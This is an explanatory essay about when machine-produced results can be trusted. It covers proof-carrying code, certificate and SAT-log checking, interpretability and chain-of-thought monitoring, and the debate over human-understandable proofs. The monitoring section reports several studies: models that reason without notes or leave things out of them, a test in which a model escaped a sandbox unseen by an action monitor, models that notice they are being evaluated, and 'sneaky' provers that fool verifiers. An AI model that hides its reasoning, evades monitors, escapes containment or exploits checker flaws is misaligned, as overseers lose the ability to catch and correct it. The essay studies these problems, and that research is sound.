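In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee at Carnegie Mellon University worked out how to run a stranger's code by checking the code itself. Applications can run faster if they install small pieces of machine code in the core of the operating system, but a bad instruction there can crash the whole computer. A digital signature shows who wrote the code, but Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, calls this protection weak because even trusted people make mistakes and may sometimes act maliciously.

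In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) had the receiver publish a safety policy. The policy has three parts: a procedure that turns any code into a logical statement that the code is safe, the rules for proving such statements, and a precondition that the receiver guarantees will hold when it runs the code. The sender proves the statement for its own code and attaches the proof. The receiver then derives the statement again from the code it received and checks the proof against it.

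Their main example is a table with one entry for each user's process. An entry consists of a tag at some address a and a number at address a + 8. A process may read both, but it may change the number only if the tag isn't 0. The sender's code adds 1 to the number when this is allowed:

1. Read the number at a + 8.
2. Read the tag at a + 8 − 8.
3. Add 1 to the number.
4. If the tag is 0, stop.
5. Write the new number to a + 8.

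Necula and Lee made the code roundabout on purpose, to show that the method works on hand-optimised programs. The receiver's procedure works backwards from the end of the code. Each write adds the condition that its address is writable, and each read that its address is readable. The test in step 4 limits the condition from step 5 to the case where the tag isn't 0. The resulting safety statement is that a + 8 and a + 8 − 8 are readable, and that a + 8 is writable if the tag isn't 0.

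The precondition already guarantees all this, except that it has a where the statement has a + 8 − 8. The proof therefore has to show that the two are equal. Processor arithmetic wraps round at 2^64, so the rules allow this step only if a fits in a register, which the precondition also guarantees. The proof checker is about five pages of C, and it checked this proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

Suppose someone deletes step 4 in transit. The receiver now derives a different statement, that a + 8 is writable whatever the tag is. The attached proof doesn't establish this, and no proof can if the rules are sound, because it doesn't follow from the precondition. If someone alters the proof instead, it either becomes invalid or proves the wrong statement, and the receiver rejects the code.

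But suppose someone changes step 3 so that it adds 2. The policy doesn't limit which number the code writes, so the safety statement stays the same, the old proof still proves it, and the receiver runs the altered code. Necula and Lee accept this because tampering can go unnoticed only if the altered code still obeys the policy. The computer is as safe as before, but the process now gets the wrong number, because the proof protects the receiver only from what the policy rules out.

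Necula and Lee also tried the method on four packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic an application receives. Each filter's proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran about ten times as fast as standard filters, which the system had to supervise at every step. They call the program that found the proofs "admittedly a toy". A better program would have found more proofs, but they would have been no more trustworthy.

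### Checking one answer at a time

Proof-carrying code lets a user verify a property of a program before running it. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) instead describes how to check individual answers from ordinary programs that supply no certificate. One of its examples is deciding whether two networks, G and H, are the same apart from the labels on their points. If the program reports that they differ, the checker picks G or H by coin toss, shuffles the chosen network's labels, and runs the program again to see whether it reports that the result matches G.

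If G and H differ, a correct program says yes whenever the checker chose G and no whenever it chose H. If they are the same, the shuffled network doesn't reveal which one the checker chose, so the program can only guess, and it contradicts itself half the time. After 20 rounds, the checker has less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing a wrong answer, and it never has to look inside the program.

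McConnell and colleagues prefer certificates because a certificate can make the checker very simple. They point out that Blum and Kannan allow complicated checkers and still assume that they are correct. The program that produces the certificate can run on an untrusted server, and its owner can keep the code secret. If someone has tampered with the program but the certificate is valid, the answer is still correct. The checker does need its own copy of the question, because a program that can alter the input could correctly answer an easier question instead.

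### Logs from SAT solvers

SAT solvers, the programs that tackle problems like 3-SAT, have taken this approach furthest. Engineers use them to verify hardware, and the fast ones depend on low-level code that is extremely hard to prove correct, so users check the solvers' logs instead. Here is a log for a formula with three variables and five conditions:

| Line | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|
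| 1 | a or b | given |
| 2 | not a, or b | given |
| 3 | a, or not b | given |
| 4 | not a, or c | given |
| 5 | not b, or not c | given |
| 6 | a | lines 1, 3 |
| 7 | b | lines 6, 2 |
| 8 | c | lines 6, 4 |
| 9 | contradiction | lines 7, 8, 5 |

To check line 6, suppose a is false. Line 1 then requires b to be true and line 3 requires it to be false, so a must be true. Lines 7 and 8 work the same way. By line 9, b and c must both be true, which line 5 forbids, so no choice of values satisfies the formula.

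*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016) describes a log format in which each new line lists the earlier lines it needs, in order of use, so the checker never has to search. A complete checker takes 25 lines of Python. The paper also presents a checker written in Rocq, with a proof that, for every formula and every log, if the checker accepts the log, no assignment satisfies the formula. This holds even if the log comes from a buggy solver or a saboteur, so for this kind of problem, a machine has checked the proof that the producer doesn't matter.

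A problem about Pythagorean triples, such as 3, 4 and 5, shows how large such logs can get. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither group contains numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c². In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) showed that the numbers up to 7,824 can be split this way but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. The split is the certificate for the first claim, and a computer can check it in a second. The second claim rules out 2^7825 possible splits, a number with 2,356 digits.

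The solver divided this task into a million cases. Heule and colleagues expected it to need 300,000 processor hours, but adjusting some "magic" constants in the rules for dividing the cases reduced this to about 35,000, or two days on 800 processor cores. Nobody has to justify the constants, because a bad choice would only have slowed the search. The log was almost 200 terabytes, but Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can recreate it in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000.

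Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later ran their verified checker on a reconstruction of the log. The check took 2,608 days of processor time, compared with roughly 1,460 days for the original search. Checking isn't always faster than finding, but in this case it meant that users no longer had to trust either the solver or an unverified checker. The verified check still didn't cover the step in which Heule and colleagues had simplified the formula before solving it. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) later covered that step too.

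The result still depends on the formula correctly translating the problem. A 19-line program generated the formula, which requires each triple to have at least one number in the first group and at least one in the second. A person can check the program in minutes without knowing how the solver works.

When the solver is outside the trusted base, AI can rewrite it without making the results less trustworthy. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), AI agents started with five solvers from a 2024 competition and revised them over 70 rounds. The best new solver solved 347 problems from the 2025 competition, while that year's winner solved 334. Four intermediate versions gave wrong results or invalid proofs, and the system automatically detected and discarded them.

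All this assumes that the system produces a certificate. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had Claude write an SMT solver without any human-written code. It solved 7,468 test problems, compared with 7,500 for Z3, a leading solver. It was also supposed to write a Lean proof for each problem with no solution, but Lean accepted only 285 of about 4,200. Most of the rest left steps too hard for Lean's automation or ran out of time. Janota and Olšák found no wrong proofs, but anyone who uses the thousands of uncertified answers has to trust the solver and its tests, as with any other software.

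### Discovery and justification

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew a similar distinction in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). The *context of discovery* is how someone arrives at an idea, and the *context of justification* is the reasons for accepting it. A chemist may first see the structure of a molecule in a dream. The dream is not evidence for or against the structure, so other chemists will want to see the experiments.

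Eamon Duede applied this to AI in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023). He was responding to philosophers who worried that scientists cannot justify results from neural networks nobody understands. Duede argued that this depends largely on how scientists use the network. Opacity matters when the only reason to believe a result is that a network produced it. In one of his cases, mathematicians had another reason. A network had learned to predict one property of a knot from others that seemed unrelated. The mathematicians worked out which properties mattered, made a conjecture, and proved a corrected version of it. Their proof justifies the theorem even though the network was opaque.

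When a model also writes the proof, it supplies the justification. But anyone can inspect a formal proof, and a checker can test it without any information about the model, so the model's opacity still affects only the discovery. The 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is an especially clear case. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that send points to points by polynomial formulas, such as (x, y) → (x + y², y). The *Jacobian determinant* of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. The example map has determinant 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, (u, v) → (u − v², v), undoes it. The conjecture was that if a map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes it.

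A counterexample needs a constant determinant and two different points that the map sends to the same place, which means the map can't be reversed. The map (x, y) → (x², y) sends (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to the same point, but it doesn't count because its determinant, 2x, varies. By July 2026 the AI model Claude Fable had helped to find a map that meets both conditions in three dimensions, so the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao remarked that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. How the model helped to find the map doesn't affect whether it meets the two conditions.

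### How much the producer's reliability matters

Few results are that easy to check. Lean's kernel has had bugs, although de Moura told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that two of Lean's alternative checkers have now been verified. People also make mistakes when they write the statements to be proved. A false claim can therefore occasionally get through, which raises the question of how much the producer's reliability matters.

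Let p be the share of a producer's claims that are false, and q the chance that a false claim gets through. If every true claim gets through, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an accepted claim is false:

P(false | accepted) = pq / (pq + 1 − p)

The table compares a producer that is wrong 10 per cent of the time with one that is wrong 90 per cent of the time.

| False claims that get through (q) | Risk if p = 10% | Risk if p = 90% |
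|---|---|---|
| All (no checker) | 10% | 90% |
| One in a million | 0.00001% | 0.0009% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| 63% | 6.6% | 85% |

Without a checker, the risk that a claim is false depends entirely on the producer. With a checker that passes one false claim in a million, the risk that an accepted claim is false is about one in 9 million for the better producer and one in 111,000 for the worse. The second risk is still 81 times the first, but both are so small that few users would go to much trouble to find out which producer they had. For ordinary mistakes and a good checker, Kleppmann and de Moura's argument therefore holds even if the checker is slightly unsound.

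This argument fails if the producer can search for the checker's errors. In Blum and Kannan's test, the one-in-a-million limit applies to every wrong answer because it comes from coin tosses that the program has no access to. A proof checker uses no randomness, so if a bug makes it accept a certain false proof, it accepts that proof every time. For a proof checker, "one in a million" can only describe how rarely ordinary mistakes trigger the bug. A producer that can trigger it deliberately can get any false claim accepted, which brings the risk back to the first row of the table.

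Even blind repetition can be enough to get a false claim past the checker. If a system makes a million attempts to prove each false claim, and each attempt has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. This gives the last row of the table. Systems that write formal proofs do make many attempts, and training them on the checker's results rewards whatever the checker accepts.

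The other failure occurs when a formal statement doesn't match the claim it is supposed to express. Suppose the checker is perfect, but 1 per cent of the formal statements are wrong in this way and the producer can prove all of them. The checker then accepts 1 per cent of false claims, as in the third row, and the producer's reliability matters again. With the worse producer, about one accepted claim in 12 (8.3 per cent) is false. Improving the checker couldn't reduce this risk, but cutting the proportion of wrong statements to 0.1 per cent would lower it to 0.9 per cent.

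## The case for examining the model that produced the output

When a formal statement doesn't match the claim it stands for, users have to ask again how reliable the model is. Most of the work people give AI systems has no formal statement. Two lines are enough to specify sorting, but nobody has written a specification for sound medical advice or a well-chosen experiment. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), agents may do open-ended work in financial services, AI safety research and critical national infrastructure. A proof kernel could not check most of that work.

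Even when there is a specification, a certificate covers only one output. Anyone can accept the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is no evidence of how the same agents will behave on their next task, or of what else they did during those 11 days on the computers they had access to. The kernel would still have accepted the proof if one of them had deleted somebody's files.

Miranda, who wants people to check only the question, suspects that most of what people care about, even love, can be put into mathematics, because probability theory is "surprisingly accommodating". That may be true in principle, but a hospital that wants to rely on an AI system's advice this year needs someone to write the specification this year.

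The alternative to checking the output is *process evidence*, which is information about how a model produced an output, drawn from its visible reasoning, its internals or its training. It can apply to any task, and a user may learn something from it about the model's next output as well as its last.

### Looking inside the model

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a well-known statement of this view. An ordinary program does something because a person programmed it to, whereas AI systems, in the words of a colleague Amodei quotes, are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the conditions of training, but nobody sets the resulting billions of numbers by hand. For systems with a great deal of autonomy, Amodei finds it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

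*Interpretability* research tries to work out what those numbers do. Developers can also question a model and watch what it does, but Amodei considers this unreliable for detecting deceit and compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists. This is a strong objection to interviews and tests, but it applies much less to a checked proof.

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found patterns of activity inside models, called *features*, that correspond to ideas a person can recognise. They can also trace how some features activate others. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activates a feature for Texas, and then Texas and "capital" together lead to Austin. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Amodei thinks even a small model may have a billion or more, so the features found were perhaps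 3 per cent of the total.

In one experiment, a team trained a fault into a model and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Finding a planted fault is easier than showing that a model has none. Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan that would detect a wide range of problems, and bet that it would exist within five to ten years. Anthropic's target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Detecting most problems would fall short of the standard for a sound proof checker, which must reject every false proof, but for a task with no specification, such a scan would be a big improvement on what users have now.

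Advocates remain concerned. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, opens with a part headed "Intellect we don't fully understand" and calls for stronger safeguards. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

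### Reading a model's visible reasoning

Developers have relied heavily on a simpler kind of process evidence. Before it answers or acts, a reasoning model writes a *chain of thought*, working notes that are usually in ordinary language. Another model, the monitor, can read these notes and flag problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, found that monitors did better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only a model's actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

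A model's visible reasoning is good evidence as long as the model needs it for hard work and can't easily choose what goes into it. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling this reasoning, and called the finding good news for monitoring.

By November the outlook was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines both conditions: how much a model can do without notes, and how well it can control the notes it writes. Models could do more without notes if they had lower *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of what comes next as if it had to choose among eight equally likely options. Some changes to a model's architecture also let it do more without notes. Reinforcement learning and training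 on text from other models could increase control over the notes. Developers work to lower perplexity because doing so makes models more capable, so OpenAI expects visible reasoning to become less useful as models improve. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, and a model that can work without notes may still write honest ones.

The UK AI Security Institute had predicted something similar in May 2026, when *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on interviews with 25 experts to set out how oversight was likely to erode. The institute published its measurements that December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

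According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. The report also describes recent models as better at leaving something out of their notes when told to, though they had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

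In another test, the institute told models to escape a simulated *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the figure excludes the many runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but according to 凤凰网科技, the institute sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

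Tests have a related weakness, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Good conduct in a test is therefore weaker evidence about conduct elsewhere.

Some of the decline may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a model when its notes are informative about its output. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, notes that fit either answer equally well carry no information about it, while notes that always let a reader predict the answer carry one bit, the maximum. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to please one. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose notes earlier training had made less informative, and monitoring improved in every case. These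 were purpose-built test models, and the experiments don't show whether the method would keep up with the trend in the largest models.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond this kind of monitoring. It is less clear what would replace it. *astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI has "no promising backup plan" yet, because it doesn't use other methods that look inside its models, although it is investing in some.

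### What outsiders can check

Developers combine many pieces of process evidence into an overall judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models might be *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. One of its claims is that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question, and tests of those models. Each ground alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, provided they would not all miss the same problem. A model that recognised tests could produce misleading results in several of them at once, and the report lists awareness of evaluation among its limitations.

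METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published a review of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If limited ability is what keeps the risk low, there will be less reason for reassurance as models improve.

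Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. Some examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than a careful reader of that version would have concluded. The following month, METR had better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but less freedom to publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

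The details in process evidence that would convince an outsider are often the ones a company wants to protect. Certificates avoid this conflict because a company can publish one without revealing its model or methods.

As process evidence gets weaker, certificates become more valuable where they exist, but they don't become more common. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 tasks and make a serious mistake in 100 of them. Certificates rule out such mistakes in 300 of the tasks, and a monitor watches all 1,000.

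| Share of mistakes the monitor catches | Mistakes missed without certificates | Prevented by certificates | Still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 50% | 50 | 15 | 35 |

When the monitor gets worse, the same 300 certificates prevent 15 missed mistakes instead of 6, but the other 700 tasks have 35 undetected mistakes instead of 14. Improving the proof checker doesn't reduce that 35. Someone has to write specifications for more of those tasks or find better process evidence.

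### Proving how accurate a model is

A proof can also use knowledge of a model's internals. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for very small networks that take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They wanted to prove that a given network is right on at least a fraction b of all inputs.

Their proofs have two parts. One is a procedure C that calculates a number from a network's weights, the values it learned in training. The other is a mathematical argument that for every network M of this design,

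C(M) ≤ accuracy of M.

Running C on a particular network then gives a b that is certain to be right for that network. The length of the proof is, in effect, the amount of calculation C does. A procedure that always returns 0 satisfies the condition but is useless. C can also find the exact accuracy by running the network on all 64^4 inputs, about 17 million, and counting the correct answers, but for lists of ten numbers there would be 64^10 inputs, more than a billion billion.

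To find something in between, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks operate. Each network gives every number in the list a weight, called *attention*, and passes the numbers on in proportion to their weights. The attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1. In the list 10, 20, 5, 19, the 20 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the 19 and more than 200,000 times as much as the 10. The network then copies the number with most of the attention to its output, which in this case is 20.

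Because the network averages what it attends to, two distractors together can't do more harm than the worse of them does alone. For example, if it gets the simpler lists 10, 20, 10, 19 and 5, 20, 5, 19 right, it must also get 10, 20, 5, 19 right. C therefore needs to examine only lists with at most three different numbers, and it can reuse much of the calculation from one list to the next. A shorter proof lumps together all the numbers well below the largest, since they get so little attention. If any list in a resulting group might fail, the proof counts every list in that group as a failure.

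| Method | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Small numbers lumped together | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2^21 (2 million) | 34.9% |

The figures are averages over 151 networks, with operation counts rounded to a power of two. Every row covers the same networks, so only the strength of the provable guarantee falls. The last row omits a refinement based on the fact that one part of the calculation hardly varies. That refinement roughly doubles the guarantee for about the same number of operations.

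Researchers can easily be wrong about how a network works. A bad explanation leads to a low guarantee but not a false one, because the condition on C holds for every network of the same design, including those that work in some other way. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to test explanations, because an explanation that captures the network better allows a shorter proof, which can establish a higher accuracy.

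A proof about a network has to use a worst-case bound for any part that nobody understands. If 100 errors of size 1 point in random directions, they usually add up to about 10. Without information about their directions, the proof has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues found that these allowances compound from one part of the network to the next until the guarantee is useless. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why the real errors stay small.

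Later work has made modest progress. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks. They could prove nothing useful with earlier explanations of the same networks. All these networks are tiny compared with the models people use. The method also needs a definition of a correct answer, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers but which we lack for advice.

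### Training models to prove their answers

A guarantee of 95 per cent doesn't tell a user whether today's answer is among the other 5. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to prove each answer to a fixed verifier. One of their examples is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Asked about 84 and 30, the model answers 6 and adds the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

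−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6.

The method guarantees that the verifier is sound on every input, apart from a small chance of error if it uses randomness. The guarantee for the model holds only on average, so it will usually give a right answer with an acceptable proof on inputs like those in its training. A user with an unusual input may get no proof, but is still protected from accepting a wrong answer. The verifier may also send the model questions. For example, a model could prove that two networks differ by answering the randomized questions in Blum and Kannan's test.

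In the experiments, a small model found the right divisor about 99 per cent of the time but could at first prove only about 60 per cent of its answers. Training it on examples that included the intermediate steps raised the share it could prove to 96 per cent. Those scores are outdated now that general models write long Lean proofs, but the verifier's guarantee still holds.

For many tasks nobody knows how to write a sound verifier, so some researchers train one instead. In a *prover-verifier game*, one network tries to persuade another, which learns to tell good arguments from bad. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves that under some versions of the rules, if both sides play as well as possible, the verifier accepts correct answers and no prover can fool it. Training may stop well short of optimal play, in which case the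 guarantee doesn't apply.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to solve school mathematics problems. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to check, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. They then trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that a small verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that it would accept, while the verifier learned from both. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training did not use their judgements, and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. A reader who finds a solution convincing therefore still needs to know which prover wrote it.

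## The case for proofs that people understand

Someone who checks a certificate and someone who studies the model behind it both want to know whether a result is correct. Many mathematicians also want a proof to show them why the theorem is true and give them ideas they can use on other problems. A proof that nobody can follow does neither, even if a kernel accepts it.

### How people come to believe a theorem

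An early version of this argument was about software. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the hope that machines would one day prove programs correct. They argued that a written proof isn't enough to make mathematicians believe a theorem. The author first shows the proof to colleagues, who look for holes. If it holds up, referees read it, and other mathematicians then simplify it, generalise it and use the theorem in their own work. Mathematicians become more confident in the theorem as it survives more of this scrutiny and use.

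Without this process, a written proof may do little to settle whether a theorem is true. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. Then a third group proved the American result by a different method, and the Japanese group went back to think about it further.

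They thought proofs about programs would never go through anything like this, because such proofs are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who gives a verifier 300 lines of code, returns hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED", and has to take the result on trust.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on proving programs correct, replied in a letter that a general election doesn't decide whether a theorem is correct. A more common reply from formal-methods researchers is that the social process can apply to the checker instead. People read the kernel, use it on thousands of unrelated proofs and write other kernels to catch its mistakes. The kernel checks proofs mechanically, so it doesn't matter if they are dull. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, in *Social Processes, Program Verification and All That* (2009), agreed that proving is a social activity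 but thought formal verification could support it.

This addresses the worry about a proof's steps, but not the worry about its statement. Experts vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but they will rarely vet a specification that one company writes for one program.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to well over a thousand cases, which a computer checked in about 1,200 hours. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this as a proof changes what "proof" means. Proofs had always been *surveyable*, meaning that a person could check the whole argument, but nobody had checked the computer's cases this way. Readers had to rely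 on the result of running a particular program on a particular machine, which Tymoczko considered the result of an experiment.

Tymoczko compared relying on a computer in a proof to a story about Martian mathematicians and a genius among them called Simon. At first Simon publishes ordinary proofs. Later he starts to write that a proof is too long to include but that he has verified it himself. The others can reconstruct only some of these results, but Simon's prestige is so great that "Simon says" becomes an accepted reason in Martian mathematics. Tymoczko thought "by computer" was the same kind of reason, though with good evidence that the computer is reliable.

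An AI model that only announces theorems is more like Simon than Appel and Haken's computer was. But if the model also writes a Lean proof, nobody has to take its word for the theorem. The philosopher Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that surveyability isn't therefore part of what a proof is. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, finished a proof of the four-color theorem in Rocq that also covered the case-checking programs. Until then, anyone who accepted the theorem had to trust programs written for this one problem. Gonthier's proof is no easier to survey, but a person can survey the theorem's statement and Rocq's kernel.

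Mathematicians largely came to accept computer proofs. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes this as a shift towards the standards of natural science, where a well-designed experiment counts as evidence alongside a theoretical argument.

### Thurston on progress

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, attributed the controversy over the four-colour theorem to a desire to understand the proof, and thought it had little to do with doubt about whether the theorem was true (*On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, 1994). Collas (2026) recounts in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that Thurston started by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, instead of how they prove theorems.

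Thurston had seen what can happen when a mathematician proves results faster than others can understand them. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, most people had left the field. They told one another that Thurston was cleaning it out, and his papers didn't explain how he thought. In his next field he put more work into sharing his way of thinking. He proved fewer theorems himself, but many others joined him.

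*Epistemic Value of Proof*, a philosophy paper, makes the related argument that a formal error matters because it is a sign that the reasoning differs from good mathematical reasoning, not because formal correctness is the goal.

Formalisation can lead to understanding. In 2020 Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, asked Lean users to check a difficult theorem of his. One of his reasons, quoted in slides by the project's leader (Commelin, 2023), was that an earlier proof of his had satisfied "some top mathematicians" and then turned out to contain a fatal mistake. Six months into the project, Scholze reported that he had learned why his argument worked. Its key step turned a problem about real numbers into a better-behaved one about whole numbers. He noticed this only because the team had to formalise some geometry he had taken for granted.

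That is a good reply to Thurston as long as people write the Lean. Agents wrote the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so nobody had to work through the details as Scholze's collaborators had. Scholze still holds that "the goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics," as he told Universiteit Leiden (2026) in June.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

In September 2026 Scholze and 24 other Fields medallists signed a declaration that Tao (2026), also a signatory, posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy"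 for understanding, and warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions that new ideas need to develop.

Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) appeared three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It reports that researchers on the problem were using Lean as a time-stamp, so that they could claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that others could follow. A rival mathematician held back one result because Lean hadn't finished checking it.

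Tao's August 2026 essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* describes what happens after someone finds a proof. Someone has to verify it and write it up clearly. Other mathematicians then digest it, which means absorbing it and using it in their own work, and finally the result enters the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI has mainly sped up finding and verifying proofs, so Tao expects a backlog at the later stages. He thinks AI will get better at writing proofs up, but warns that a polished AI text can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Human authors tend to write awkwardly or with unusual care where they struggled, which shows readers where to slow down.

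The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) gives a good example of what people learn from problems they can't solve. When he was about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by writing down the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, and the differences between those are always 6. He never found a proof, but the attempt helped him understand such differences much better when a teacher covered them years later. Still, Gowers says that some mathematicians want understanding mainly to solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell them, or himself, that their motives are wrong.

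Other critics were less sympathetic. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), published on the website Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians constantly use theorems they don't fully understand. One is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is thousands of pages long, more than any one person can absorb. In the other response, Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, says that universities spent decades rewarding people for how many papers they produced, and that it would be strange to blame machines for being good at producing them.

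Doğan has a point about the incentives. Nguyen's comparison is weaker, because each part of the classification had an author who understood it and could answer questions about it. An AI-generated proof may not have anyone like that.

### Whether a Lean check is an appeal to authority

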